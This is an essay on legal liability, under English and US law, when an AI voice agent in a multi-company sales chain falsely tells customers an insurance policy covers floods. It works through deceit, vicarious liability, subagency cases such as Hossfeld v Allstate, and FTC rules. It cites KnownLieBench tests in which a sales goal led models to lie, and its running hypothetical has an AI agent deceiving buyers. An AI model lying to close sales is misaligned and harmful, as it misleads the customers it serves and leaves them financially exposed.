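The court asked whether the programmer had known, or should have known, that the offer would only ever be accepted by someone who was mistaken, and had acted to exploit that. The programmer did not need to foresee the exact mistake. Knowledge gained after the code was finished would also count, if the programmer or the person running the program learned of the mistake and let the program continue in order to profit from it. The majority found no such knowledge at B2C2. One judge, Lord Mance, dissented. According to *Algorithmic contracts*, a commentary in the Singapore Law Review, he would have asked what would be obvious to a reasonable person.

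This reasoning is hard to apply to the voice agent. *Quoine* was about mistakes in contracts, not deceit, and B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output. A programmer who sets a price in such a program knows what it will offer, but the call centre's manager can't know exactly what a language model will say. The developer, the reseller and the call centre also each did part of what one programmer did for B2C2.

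The court's attention to later knowledge is more useful. Suppose in March the manager first hears the voice agent falsely promise flood cover, but leaves it running because sales are good. If $2 million of the customers' losses came from calls before then and $3 million from later ones, the case for deceit would be much stronger for the $3 million.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also bases deceit on the intent of the people behind the software. Under its July 2026 statement, as Enyo Law summarises it, a chatbot's falsehood can amount to deceit only if the developer or user meant the AI to produce it, or did not care whether it was true, and also wanted someone to believe it. Slaughter and May add that the person must have known enough about the limits within which the AI would make its statements. The statement is not law, but *AI liability clarified* notes that English judges have adopted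 earlier ones on cryptoassets and smart contracts. Deliberate fraud is also at the edge of the statement's scope, which the taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* describes as harms that nobody caused deliberately.

On this approach, a call centre manager who tells a voice agent to "promise flood cover", knowing that the policy has none, commits deceit in the ordinary way. A manager who sets only a sales target may not have committed deceit, even if the target leads the agent to lie. If the manager didn't know that a business goal alone can lead a model to lie, as it did in the KnownLieBench tests, they would not have intended the lies. Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, sees a fundamental challenge here, because the law of misrepresentation depends on human intention.

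### Judging AI by objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that the law should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, rather than search for its actual intent. Where a rule requires a person to have acted knowingly or recklessly, they would instead ask whether those who designed, maintained and used the AI took reasonable care.

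Ayres and Balkin base their main argument on why the law considers a person's state of mind at all. In the US, for instance, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because fear of being sued might otherwise stop people from speaking about public affairs. An AI program has no liberty to protect and no fear of lawsuits, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give its users the benefit of that rule. They also argue that nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with software.

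In their defamation example, an AI model generates false claims that a real person committed crimes. One company may have trained the model, another adapted it and a third offered it to the public. Each would owe the victim a duty that depends on its role, as the makers of a product's parts do. In the insurer's case, a court would ask whether the developer had tested the model for false statements, whether the reseller had built in a check, and whether the call centre had compared the voice agent's answers with the policy. The court could answer these questions without finding one person who knew everything.

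A 2023 US Senate bill, which Ayres and Balkin mention in a footnote, would have applied a similar idea to financial fraud. It would have made a company strictly liable for certain breaches of securities law involving AI, with no need to prove a guilty state of mind, unless the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

But deceit is an accusation of dishonesty, and the *Armstrong* judges insisted on actual fraud. If a court presumed that the voice agent intended to mislead customers and then attributed that intention to the call centre, it could treat a merely careless company as a fraudster. Ayres and Balkin's test of reasonable care avoids this, but it means their proposal changes less for the flood customers, who could already try to sue for negligence. The proposal would matter most where a law offers no remedy without intent.

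The premise that AI lacks intentions can also be disputed. Ayres and Balkin limited it to the programs available in 2024. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite experiments in which AI agents kept to their goals and formed their own strategies. They would let courts weigh several factors and treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the AI a legal person. Jones Walker, a US law firm, explains that they separate an AI system's legal status from how to attribute intent and responsibility for what it does. A voice agent that promised flood cover while recording the exclusion would be a stronger candidate for this treatment than one that repeated an outdated brochure. The customers would still need a rule that made a company responsible for the agent's conduct.

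Another difficulty is that reasonable care usually covers only foreseeable harms, and AI systems often do unexpected things. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injury under US negligence law, predicts that developers will argue that a harm was unforeseeable because it came about in a novel or obscure way. The article rejects this argument on the grounds that it would misallocate responsibility. The insurer's case should be easier than many, because a false statement about cover is an obvious risk of automated insurance sales even if nobody can predict the wording. But reasonable care could still leave the customers without compensation, because if each company had done sensible checks and the voice agent lied anyway, nobody would have been negligent.

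### When ignoring a warning becomes recklessness

Recklessness in deceit means not caring whether a statement is true, which is worse than being careless about checking it. Devlin, for example, called Skinner's assurance about the bungalow "perhaps rather a rash statement" and thought it would have been natural to ask more questions, but he would not infer dishonesty from the failure to do so. In *Quoine*, by contrast, the court treated wilful blindness, or shutting one's eyes to the obvious, as actual knowledge.

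Neither case involved a language model, so the following results for the call centre are inferences from them:

| What the manager knows and does | Likely state of mind |
|---|---|
| Knows that AI models make mistakes, and tests the voice agent on the policy's exclusions | Innocent |
| Knows the same, but runs no tests | Careless |
| Receives several complaints about flood cover and puts off reading them | Careless, and closer to reckless as they accumulate |
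| Suspects that the recordings contain false promises and tells staff not to listen | Wilfully blind, which a court may treat as knowledge |
| Hears a false promise and leaves the voice agent running | Knowing or reckless about later calls |

A general warning that AI can be wrong therefore proves little about any one statement. A complaint that names the false statement is much stronger evidence, but someone has to receive it. The publishers in the Munich case sent Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. They said a search on 10 February still produced a similar overview. Google asked for more information on 24 February. The court held that Google could have compared the overview with its sources and had not done so even after the complaints.

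Google's state of mind did not matter to that order. In a claim for deceit on the same facts, it would matter whether anyone had consciously considered the complaint or it had just sat in a queue. Under Devlin's distinction, a company could try to defend itself by showing that nobody had read the warnings it received, though this defence would be weaker if the company had set up its complaints system so that nobody would read them.

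In the insurer's chain, the warnings would probably go to the insurer rather than the call centre, because customers know only the insurer's name. They may complain only after a flood. After reading a few complaints, the insurer would know both that the policy excludes floods and that someone is promising the opposite. If it then said nothing to keep the sales going, it would resemble a principal who deliberately keeps an agent ignorant. But the customers would still have to show that the call centre was speaking for the insurer, even though the insurer had never heard of it.

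## Vicarious liability and the need for authority at each layer

If the flood customers can show that the call centre was careless or dishonest, they have a claim against it. To claim against the insurer as well, they need a rule that makes the insurer liable for another company's wrong. The main one is vicarious liability, which makes one person liable for another's wrong even if the first person was not at fault. It makes employers liable for wrongs by their employees, and principals liable for some wrongs by their legal agents.

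### Why the wrongdoer must be a person

Vicarious liability requires a person who committed the wrong. An AI system is not a person in law, so it can't owe or breach a duty of care. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce therefore concludes that nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system itself, although an employer may be vicariously liable for a worker who misuses one. The call centre would be liable for a supervisor who ordered the voice agent to promise flood cover, much as if the supervisor had made the calls.

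US law reaches a similar result by treating software as a tool. Under a comment to section 1.04 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. It is an instrument of the person who uses it. If it malfunctions, even unexpectedly, that person's legal position is the same as with any other faulty instrument. The comment was written in 2006, long before software could hold a sales call, and a court could decide that it no longer fits.

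A company, unlike software, is a legal person, so the call centre can commit a wrong of its own, such as failing to check the voice agent's answers. A court may then hold a company above it in the chain of contracts liable for that wrong. But if nobody at the call centre was at fault, there may be no wrong for which a company above it could be vicariously liable, unless a statute prohibits the false statement regardless of fault.

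The customers therefore have to test the three contracts for services between the insurer and the call centre. The software contracts do not matter here because the reseller and the developer do not sell insurance on anyone's behalf.

### Employees, contractors and legal agents

An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their employment, sometimes even if it forbade them. US courts decide who is an employee mainly by asking whether the hiring company has the right to control how the work is done. A company is generally not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, which runs its own business and chooses its own methods. In English law, vicarious liability also covers relationships that resemble employment, but the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020) that it does not cover contractors who are genuinely in business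 for themselves.

Every firm in the insurer's chain is a separate business, so the customers are unlikely to succeed by arguing that one of the firms is an employee. But a contractor can also be a legal agent. The estate agents in *Armstrong*, for example, ran their own business and acted for Strain when they sold the bungalow.

The companies can't settle the question by choosing a label. In *Krakauer v. Dish Network, L.L.C.*, an opinion for a US federal appeals court, Wilkinson (2019) explained that agency law protects outsiders, whom a disclaimer in someone else's contract does not protect. The contract's terms still matter, but companies "have to actually have" an independent-contractor relationship if they want its benefits.

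### The tests for authority

A principal is liable for a legal agent's act if it authorised the act, led the customer to believe it had, or accepted the act afterwards. The table's definitions of these grounds follow those quoted from the *Hossfeld v. Allstate* appeal in TCPAWorld's *ARE YOU IN GOOD HANDS?* (2026), a commentary on telemarketing law. Subagency extends these grounds to agents appointed by another agent.

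| Doctrine | Test | Evidence that would help the flood customers |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done towards it, that the principal wants it to act this way | A contract, script or instruction from the insurer that was meant for the call centre |
| Apparent authority | The customer reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, because of something the principal said or did | A letter from the insurer that calls the caller its representative |
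| Ratification | The principal knows the material facts and accepts the act or its benefits | Premiums that the insurer kept after learning of the false promises |
| Subagency | An agent appoints another agent, with actual or apparent authority from the principal to do so | The insurer's permission for each appointment down to the call centre |

Actual authority can be express, as when a contract allows an agency to hire telemarketers, or implied from the principal's behaviour. In *Krakauer*, the trial judge told the jury that a principal could consent to an agent's conduct by knowing of similar past conduct and not objecting. According to Kirsch (2021) in *Bilek v. Federal Insurance Company*, a claimant relying on actual authority must eventually prove that an agency relationship existed, that the principal controlled or had the right to control the agent's conduct, and that the conduct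 fell within the scope of the agency.

Apparent authority depends on what the principal did. If the voice agent says "I'm calling from your insurer", that claim alone doesn't make the insurer liable, however convincing it sounds.

### Hossfeld v. Allstate

On 24 June 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit applied these tests to a chain much like the insurer's. Jason Fleming and Daniel Gilmond owned the two Allstate agencies that hired Transfer Kings, which passed the calls to Atlantic without telling them. Another company, KP Leads, sold the list of numbers and claimed that everyone on it had agreed to be called.

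In *Hossfeld v. Allstate Insurance Co*, the district judge, Gottschall (2024), described how Allstate allowed its agencies to use telemarketers with which it had no contract, provided that they followed its calling rules. Allstate also kept a list of telemarketers that the agencies could not use. Under a proposal from the telemarketer Transfer Kings, Fleming paid in advance for each interested person it transferred to his agency. These people had to be between 25 and 65, with no accidents in the past three years and no existing Allstate insurance. Telemarketers like Transfer Kings had no access to Allstate's tool for checking numbers against its do-not-call list.

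Robert Hossfeld, whose number was on that list, received the twelve calls between 11 November 2020 and 8 February 2021, and asked seven times for the calls to stop. He also gave false names and pretended to want a quote. He said he did this to find out who was calling, and Allstate produced no evidence to contradict him. Some of the calls led to quotes from the agencies, but he never bought a policy.

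In March 2024 Gottschall ruled for Hossfeld without a trial. Allstate recognised in its rules that its agencies would hire outside telemarketers, so Fleming and Gilmond had authority to appoint Transfer Kings. They also had enough control over the work, because they chose the target market, set the filters and could approve the script. Nobody had argued that Transfer Kings was forbidden to subcontract. Gottschall also found the violations willful, which raised the possible damages to $18,000 for the twelve calls.

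That reasoning drew on *Desai v. ADT* (2015), which involved another four-company chain. ADT, which sells home security, hired a marketing company. That company used a second one, which bought leads from a third. The third company made millions of automated calls. ADT did not learn of some of these relationships until someone sued. The court still found subagency, largely because the contracts further down the chain gave one subcontractor control over the scripts, target markets and screening.

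The Seventh Circuit reversed Gottschall's ruling. Judge Amy St. Eve, writing for the court, required "appointing authority at each level" between the principal and the subagent. *Unanimous Seventh Circuit Panel Limits TCPA Liability For Downstream Telemarketers* (Maatman, Riley and Garippo, 2026) explains that Fleming and Gilmond probably had authority to hire Transfer Kings. But nothing Allstate had said or done gave Transfer Kings authority to hire Atlantic.

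Hossfeld pointed out that Allstate's contracts did not limit delegation to one level. According to *Court Finds Insurer Not Liable for TCPA Subagent's Violation* (Sampen, 2026), St. Eve found this insufficient because an agency relationship does not exist unless someone authorises it. The main difference from the lower court's ruling is that the Seventh Circuit asked whether Allstate had permitted the subcontract, whereas Gottschall had asked whether anyone prohibited it.

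Hossfeld's other arguments failed. He had no evidence that Allstate had led him to believe Atlantic was its agent, or that he had relied on such a belief. He argued that Allstate had ratified the calls by accepting the benefits of a campaign that produced hundreds of policies. But the law allowed him to sue only over calls to himself, and he had bought nothing.

He also argued that Allstate had ratified the calls by failing to act. Gottschall had noted evidence that the owner of Transfer Kings mentioned Atlantic in emails to Allstate in December 2020, about two months before the last call. The Seventh Circuit was satisfied with Allstate's response. Allstate had traced the calls to Transfer Kings, investigated, and within a few months banned its agencies from using either company.

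Hossfeld also wanted to sue on behalf of other people. The court refused because he had identified only 33 numbers on Allstate's list that the campaign had called, and it usually expects a class to have about 40 members. *7th Circuit Stands By Ruling That Insurer Is Not Liable* (Mealey's, 2026) reported on 28 July that the court had declined to reconsider.

### Why Dish lost

The satellite-television company Dish lost two similar cases, one brought by governments and the other by consumers. The government case, *United States of America v. DISH Network L.L.C* (Easterbrook, 2020), concerned four retailers that sold Dish's service by phone. Dish had hired each of them directly, and they entered orders straight into its computer system. Their contracts required them to follow Dish's business rules, which Dish could change at any time for any reason. Easterbrook, also writing for the Seventh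 Circuit, held that this made them legal agents, despite contract terms to the contrary.

Dish objected that it had told the retailers to obey the law. Easterbrook replied that such a general instruction does not protect a principal when an agent breaks the law while doing the job it was given. Dish knew about the illegal calls and continued to profit from them. Easterbrook contrasted this with an earlier case in which a small business asked a marketing firm to send about 100 faxes locally. The firm sent more than 4,500 others across a wider area without the business's knowledge or permission, and the business was liable only for the faxes it had authorised.

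The trial court had found more than 66 million violations and ordered Dish to pay $280 million, or about $4 a violation. Easterbrook upheld most of the findings on liability but set the amount aside because the trial judge had based it on Dish's profits instead of starting from the harm. Dish then settled for $210 million, with $126 million going to the federal government and $84 million to four states, according to the Department of Justice's *DISH Network to Pay $210 Million for Telemarketing Violations*.

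Krakauer, the plaintiff in the consumers' case, had complained to Dish about calls from Satellite Systems Network, one of the same four retailers. The jury awarded $400 for each illegal call, and the trial judge tripled that, bringing the judgment to $61.2 million for 18,066 people. Dish could decide what technology the retailer used and what records it kept, and let it use Dish's name and logo. In 2009 Dish had promised 46 state attorneys general that it would make its marketers follow the law, but it did nothing to monitor Satellite Systems Network.

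*Bilek* is closer to the insurer's case. Federal Insurance Company hired Health Insurance Innovations to sell its health insurance. Health Insurance Innovations then hired lead generators, which made two automated calls to Christopher Bilek. He alleged that Federal had authorised the callers to use its approved scripts, trade name and private pricing information, and that Health Insurance Innovations gave them quotes during the calls. A lower court dismissed the case because he had not alleged that Federal controlled the timing, number or location of the calls. The Seventh Circuit revived it because he did not need to describe the relationship in that much detail before seeing the companies' evidence.

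| Case | Firms between the company and the caller | What the company had done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Krakauer* (2019) | None | Controlled the retailer, knew of its illegal calls and did little | Liable; $61.2 million judgment |
| *United States v. Dish* (2020) | None | Controlled the retailers' sales work and knew of their illegal calls | Liable; $210 million settlement |
| *Bilek* (2021) | One | Allegedly authorised the callers to use its scripts, name and prices | Case allowed to continue; no ruling on final liability |
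| *Hossfeld* (2026) | Two | Authorised its agencies to hire telemarketers, but not the telemarketers to hire others | Not liable |

Control at the top of the chain doesn't explain these results, because Allstate could also change its agencies' rules whenever it liked. Gottschall thought Allstate had effectively conceded that it would have been liable if Fleming and Gilmond had made the calls themselves. But Dish dealt directly with the companies that made the calls and knew what they were doing, while Allstate had no such relationship with Atlantic.

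*Bilek* and *Hossfeld* are harder to compare because the courts decided them at different stages. The *Bilek* court had to assume that the allegations were true, including the allegation that the insurer's permission extended to the callers. Hossfeld had already had the chance to gather evidence and found no such permission. Atlantic's callers also named Allstate and helped sell its policies, which suggests that using a company's name is not enough to make the company liable unless it allowed that use.

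### From unwanted calls to false statements

All these cases are about unwanted calls, not false statements. An unwanted call is a wrong whether or not the person believes the caller, but a customer who sues over a false statement usually has to have believed it and acted on it. This makes apparent authority more useful in a case about a false statement. Section 7.08 of the Restatement makes a principal liable for certain wrongs, which can include false statements, that an agent commits through apparent authority when dealing with an outsider. The flood customers relied on what they heard and bought policies, so they would not have Hossfeld's problem proving reliance. They would still need to trace their belief to something the insurer did.

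Ratification may also be easier to prove because the flood customers paid premiums, which the insurer has, whereas Hossfeld bought nothing. But the insurer would need to have known about the false promises when it accepted the premiums or decided to keep them.

Another difference is that permission to sell a policy doesn't include permission to lie about it. But courts often hold principals liable for unauthorised wrongs that agents commit while doing authorised work, as Easterbrook held Dish liable for its retailers' calls. A false promise made to close a sale resembles those calls more than the small business's extra faxes, because the insurer wanted the sale. So if the call centre had authority to sell for the insurer, an instruction to be truthful would probably not protect the insurer from liability. The court in *Dish* applied an Ohio law against deceptive sales practices, among other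 laws, but again only to unwanted calls.

The Seventh Circuit's decision also has limited reach, because it binds federal trial courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin and concerns a federal telemarketing law. Claims for deceit or negligence would usually depend on state agency law. Many states follow the same Restatement, and Kirsch noted that Illinois law agrees with it, but state courts could still decide a case about false statements differently.

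### The insurer's chain, one contract at a time

If a court followed *Hossfeld*, it would examine each contract for services in turn:

1. **Insurer to sales agency.** The agency sells the policy under a contract with the insurer. If the insurer can direct how it sells, the agency is a legal agent with actual authority.
2. **Sales agency to telemarketing firm.** The agency needs the insurer's permission to appoint a subagent. A clause that lets it hire outside telemarketers, like Allstate's, should be enough.
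3. **Telemarketing firm to call centre.** The telemarketing firm also needs permission that comes from the insurer. It has none, because the insurer has never authorised it to pass on the calls. The contract's failure to forbid this doesn't help the customers.

The chain of authority breaks at the third contract, so the insurer would not be vicariously liable on the basis of actual authority. The sales agency has a similar defence, since it hired the telemarketing firm to make the calls and did not agree to anyone else making them. But the telemarketing firm chose the call centre. If it also kept the right to control how the call centre sold the policy, it could be vicariously liable for the call centre's wrong. In the earlier example, the telemarketing firm had closed and had no assets, so the customers would have to try to recover the $5 million from the call centre alone.

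Small changes to the facts could make the insurer liable. If its contract allowed the agency "and its contractors" to hire others for telephone sales, the telemarketing firm could rely on that permission to appoint the call centre, provided the agency passed it on. This would hold even if the insurer never learned the call centre's name. If the insurer had instead authorised whoever made the calls to use its scripts and live quotes, the customers could argue, as Bilek did, that the callers had actual authority.

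Apparent authority would need some contact between the insurer and the customers. For example, the insurer might send each buyer a welcome letter that says "Our representative has explained your cover" and gives them 14 days to cancel. A customer who would otherwise have checked the exclusions might rely on the letter and keep the policy. The insurer would have endorsed the caller's explanation without knowing who gave it. A letter that only listed the exclusions would instead give the customer a reason to doubt the caller.

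Suppose 50 customers complain in March that callers promised them flood cover. If the insurer investigates, stops the sales, corrects the false promise and offers refunds, it has a good defence to the claim that it ratified the sales, as Allstate did. If it files the complaints away and keeps collecting premiums until a flood in June, those 50 customers have a strong argument that it accepted the sales knowing how the call centre made them. Customers who did not complain would find it harder to argue this, unless the complaints showed that every caller was using the same script.

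If authority existed at every level, US law could also help with the problem of divided knowledge. Easterbrook held that what Dish's retailers knew about their own calls counted as Dish's knowledge. By that reasoning, an insurer that knows its policy excludes floods could also be treated as knowing what the call centre tells people. This goes further than *Armstrong* does in English law. But Easterbrook was deciding whether Dish knew enough to face a statutory penalty, and a court might still require at least one person to have been dishonest before finding deceit.

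### An AI agent that chooses another company's agent

Suppose the voice agent can find other AI agents and pass work to them during a call. It picks a quotation agent run by a company that nobody in the chain has dealt with before, and the quotation agent tells the customer that the policy covers floods. None of the cases above involved this situation, but their reasoning suggests how a court might approach it.

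The voice agent can't appoint a subagent in its own right, because it isn't a legal agent. If it is the call centre's instrument, its choice counts as the call centre's. The court would then ask whether the call centre had authority to bring in another company, and whether that authority traced back to the insurer. In the example, the chain of authority has already broken above the call centre, so the insurer would not be vicariously liable for the quotation company either.

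Even with authority at every level above it, the quotation company may not be a legal agent. It would have to agree to act on another party's behalf and under that party's control. A company that answers automated requests from anyone who pays may just be supplying a service. Kirsch discussed an earlier case in which T-Mobile sent its customers a text message offering a free Subway sandwich. The court held that a contract between the two companies was not enough by itself to make T-Mobile Subway's agent. But in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court allowed a claim to proceed on the theory that a software supplier had acted as its customers' agent.

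Companies could deal with this by giving permission in advance. The insurer might approve a list of quotation companies, require each to accept its terms, and allow every firm in the chain to use any company on the list. The voice agent could then choose among those companies during a call without breaking the chain of authority, even though no person made the choice. If the contracts did not cover such choices, *Hossfeld* suggests that the omission would favour the insurer.

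Each additional company also adds a level at which the customers must prove authority. Suppose, for illustration, that they have an 80% chance of proving it at any one level and that the levels are independent. With three levels, their chance of proving it at every level is 0.8³, or about 51%. With six, it is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Real levels are not independent, because one broad clause could authorise all of them. But without such a clause, AI agents extending the chain during a call could soon make it too long for the customers to prove authority all the way to the insurer.

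### Whether the rule encourages ignorance

The obvious objection to *Hossfeld* is that it gives companies a reason not to know their subcontractors. One insurer might approve every subcontractor, supply the scripts and listen to calls, while another hires an agency and asks no questions. If callers in both chains promise flood cover, the first insurer's customers will have much better evidence of permission and control, so the more careful insurer could be more likely to pay.

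In response to the decision, Maatman and colleagues, whose firm defends companies in such cases, advise companies to make sure their vendor contracts do not authorise several levels of delegation. They call this an "easy fix" that will prevent large class actions. The advice could also protect customers if companies enforce a ban on further subcontracting. But a company could get much of the legal benefit by leaving permission to subcontract out of the contract and never checking who makes the calls.

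The usual reply is that agency rests on consent. Vicarious liability makes a company pay for a wrong it did not commit, and the justification is that the company agreed to let someone act for it and had a right to control them. Allstate had not agreed to let Atlantic act for it. TCPAWorld, which is also written by lawyers who advise companies, says companies should not be liable for vendors they "neither authorized, controlled, nor knew existed". Without some requirement of consent, a company could be liable for any stranger who decided to sell its products and claim a commission.

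*Dish* gives another reason for a limit. The governments argued that Dish caused its retailers' violations simply by hiring them to sell its service. Easterbrook was sceptical, because on that reasoning Dish would also have caused its retailers' speeding offences and thefts from customers.

Courts can also reject a company's claim that it did not know, but this is a limited answer to the objection. The trial judge in *Krakauer* found that even a cursory investigation would have revealed the illegal calls, and described Dish's supposed mistake as "willful ignorance". But Satellite Systems Network was already Dish's legal agent, and the judge was deciding whether to triple the damages, not whether an agency relationship existed. A company that has never authorised a subcontractor could still rely on *Hossfeld*, at least until it learned enough to ratify what the subcontractor did.

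The consent requirement is a good reason not to treat Atlantic as Allstate's agent, but it leaves companies with an incentive to ignore how calls are made, because they can profit from calls they never authorised. The campaign brought Allstate hundreds of policies. Vicarious liability is poorly suited to deciding whether such a company should have checked, because that question concerns the company's own conduct. Other rules, such as non-delegable duties and liability for knowingly assisting a wrongdoer, do not require authority at every level.

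Complaints limit how long an insurer can remain ignorant. People can complain about unwanted calls within days, but the flood customers may not complain until the insurer refuses a claim.

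## Duties that apply even where authority is missing

The insurer is probably not vicariously liable for the flood calls, because it never authorised the telemarketing firm to pass the calls on to the call centre. But it could still be liable for breaking a duty of its own. Several duties in English and US law might apply. They depend on the insurer's relationship with its customers, on what it knew, or on what it did to prevent fraud, so there is no need to trace permission from one contract to the next.

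### Non-delegable duties

A company that hires a contractor usually has to take care only in its own part of the work, such as choosing someone competent. If the company has a non-delegable duty, it may still hand over the work, but it is also liable if the contractor does it carelessly.

The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. Essex council was responsible for the school, but an independent contractor had supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard, so the council was not vicariously liable for them. The lower courts dismissed her claim that the council had a non-delegable duty, but the Supreme Court let it go ahead.

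Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, wanted to stop this exception "from eating up the rule" that negligence depends on a person's own fault. Leaving aside cases about dangerous work and hazards on roads, he found that such duties had five features in common:

| Feature | The swimming lesson | The flood calls |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant is especially vulnerable, or depends on the defendant for protection from injury | A child at school | Mostly adults, who risk losing money |
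| An earlier relationship puts the claimant in the defendant's care and gives the defendant a positive duty to protect them | The school had charge of its pupils | No relationship before the call, and afterwards only an insurance contract |
| The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs the duty | Pupils and parents did not choose the swimming teacher | Customers do not choose who sells the policy |
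| The defendant has handed a contractor an integral part of that duty, along with its control over the claimant | Swimming was part of the school's teaching | Only if the insurer had a duty to explain the policy, and even then it had no control over the customers |
| The contractor was careless in that same task | The girl alleged this | Likely, if the call centre never checked the voice agent's answers |

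The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce added a discussion of non-delegable duties to the final version of its statement on AI. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes the taskforce's example, in which an NHS trust (a body that runs public hospitals) buys a diagnostic tool from a developer and uses it on patients. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't avoid liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it has taken on. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. It could then ask a court to make the developer contribute to the damages (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026, *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*).

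Such a duty is most useful to a patient whose doctor had good reason to trust the tool. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) points out that the doctor could then argue that there was no negligence.

The example does not settle whether the patient must show that someone was careless. In *Woodland*, the duty was to ensure that whoever did the work took care, so someone had to have been careless. Software can't be negligent, so on that reasoning the patient would need to show carelessness by the developer or by someone at the trust. If a careful developer would have missed the defect too, the fifth feature would be missing. The Taskforce's example, as the lawyers summarise it, does not include the condition that someone was careless. A court would have to decide whether using AI makes the trust's duty stricter than the council's.

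The harder problem for the flood customers is that the insurer probably never took on the task of advising them. Lord Sumption distinguished a body that must perform a task from one that need only arrange it. The Ministry of Defence was not responsible for a hospital's negligence towards a soldier's family, because it had only arranged the treatment. A council that hired taxis to take children to school was not liable for the taxi firm's negligence either. An insurer would similarly argue that it arranges for other companies to sell its policies and does not itself advise the buyers.

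The customers would have a stronger case if the insurer had told them in writing before the call, "Our advisers will check that this policy suits your home". They could then argue that the insurer had taken on the job of explaining the cover and handed it to others. They would still have to persuade a court to extend the duty from children and patients to adults who lost money.

A statute could give deceived customers a stronger argument. Lord Sumption noted that a defendant also remains responsible for a contractor's work when a statute imposes a positive duty on the defendant personally. A law that required the insurer itself to explain exclusions before each sale might therefore make it liable for a sales caller it had never heard of. Without such a law or a promise to advise, a non-delegable duty probably does not cover sales statements.

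### The US telemarketing rule

US law has a disclosure duty similar to this. The *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (eCFR, 2010), an FTC regulation, forbids "any seller or telemarketer" to misrepresent a material restriction on what it is selling and requires them to disclose such restrictions before the customer agrees to pay. Neither provision mentions intent. A "seller" includes anyone who provides goods or services for payment in a telemarketing transaction, so a company can be one without making any calls.

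The FTC could therefore argue that the insurer itself failed to disclose the flood exclusion, even if someone else made the call. The insurer would reply that the rule applies only to those who "engage in" the forbidden conduct, and that it did not engage in a call it knew nothing about.

The rule also prohibits giving "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that they are breaking its main prohibitions. Examples in the FTC's business guide, *Who Must Comply with the Amended TSR?*, include providing mailing lists or automated dialling software, directly or indirectly, and helping to write sales scripts. Delivering lunch to the telemarketer's office or cleaning it would not be enough.

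Conscious avoidance, like wilful blindness, generally means suspecting the truth and deliberately not finding out. Suppose a complaints manager at the insurer notices that callers are promising flood cover from numbers that don't belong to the sales agency. The manager asks the agency who is making the calls. The agency replies that the insurer would be better off not knowing, and the manager drops the subject. If the insurer keeps issuing policies and paying commission on those sales, the FTC would have a good argument that the insurer consciously avoided knowing and that its payments were substantial assistance.

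An insurer with no reason for suspicion would not be liable for assisting. The telemarketing firm would find it harder to defend itself, because it dealt directly with the call centre and gave it the brochure and the work. But it would still be liable for assisting only if it knew of the false promises or avoided finding out. The FTC warns suppliers of payment software not to sell it with their "eyes closed" to what the buyer is doing, and a regulator might apply the same reasoning to a reseller of voice agents.

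The insurer may have another defence because US federal law leaves most insurance regulation to the states. According to the FTC's guide, the rule does not apply to insurance telemarketing if state law regulates it and enforcing the rule would conflict with that law and effectively replace it. A telemarketer working for a bank must follow the rule even though the bank is exempt, but one selling insurance may not have to.

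### FTC v. LeadClick

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deception in general but doesn't expressly mention those who help others deceive. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media, LLC* (2016), the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, nevertheless held a marketing network liable for false claims that other companies had written.

LeanSpa sold weight-loss and "colon-cleanse" products online. It hired LeadClick, which ran a network of independent advertisers known as affiliates. Some affiliates promoted the products on fake news sites, with photographs of reporters who had supposedly tested them and comments from invented customers. An FTC investigator identified 24 affiliate sites that had each sent at least 1,000 people through the network, and all 24 were fake news sites.

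LeanSpa agreed to pay LeadClick a fee, typically $35 to $45, for each person who followed an affiliate's advertisement and signed up for a free trial. LeadClick owed the affiliate 80–90% of that fee and kept the rest, so both earned more when more people signed up. These payments resemble the commissions in the insurer's chain.

LeadClick argued that only the affiliates were liable, because it had not created the false content. The court rejected this and held that a company is liable if it knew about the deception and either took part directly or had the authority to control it. "Authority" here means the power to approve or stop the deceptive content, and does not require a chain of permissions like the one missing in *Hossfeld*.

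LeadClick met every part of the test:

- **Knowledge.** Its staff discussed the fake sites, and one account manager admitted seeing false information on them.
- **Participation.** Its staff recruited the affiliates, edited their pages and bought advertising space that led to them. When one affiliate thought of removing a fake reporter's photograph, an employee advised him to keep it and add the word "advertorial".
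- **Control.** Its standard contract required affiliates to submit their pages for approval.

The court held LeadClick liable for its own conduct, which included letting the deception continue when it could have stopped it. The court insisted that this was not liability for aiding someone else's deception, which the FTC Act may not allow. In *Does the FTC Get a Free Pass From Section 230?*, Goldman criticises the court for relying heavily on an earlier case about unfair practices, a separate part of section 5, and ignoring the difference.

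The court also relied on a case closer to the flood calls. IAB Marketing Associates sold memberships in a trade association and hired outside telemarketers, who misdescribed them as equivalent to major medical insurance. No evidence showed that the company had told them to say this, but it hired them knowing what they were saying and could have ordered them to stop. The court in that case saw "no merit" in the company's defence that the telemarketers were independent contractors.

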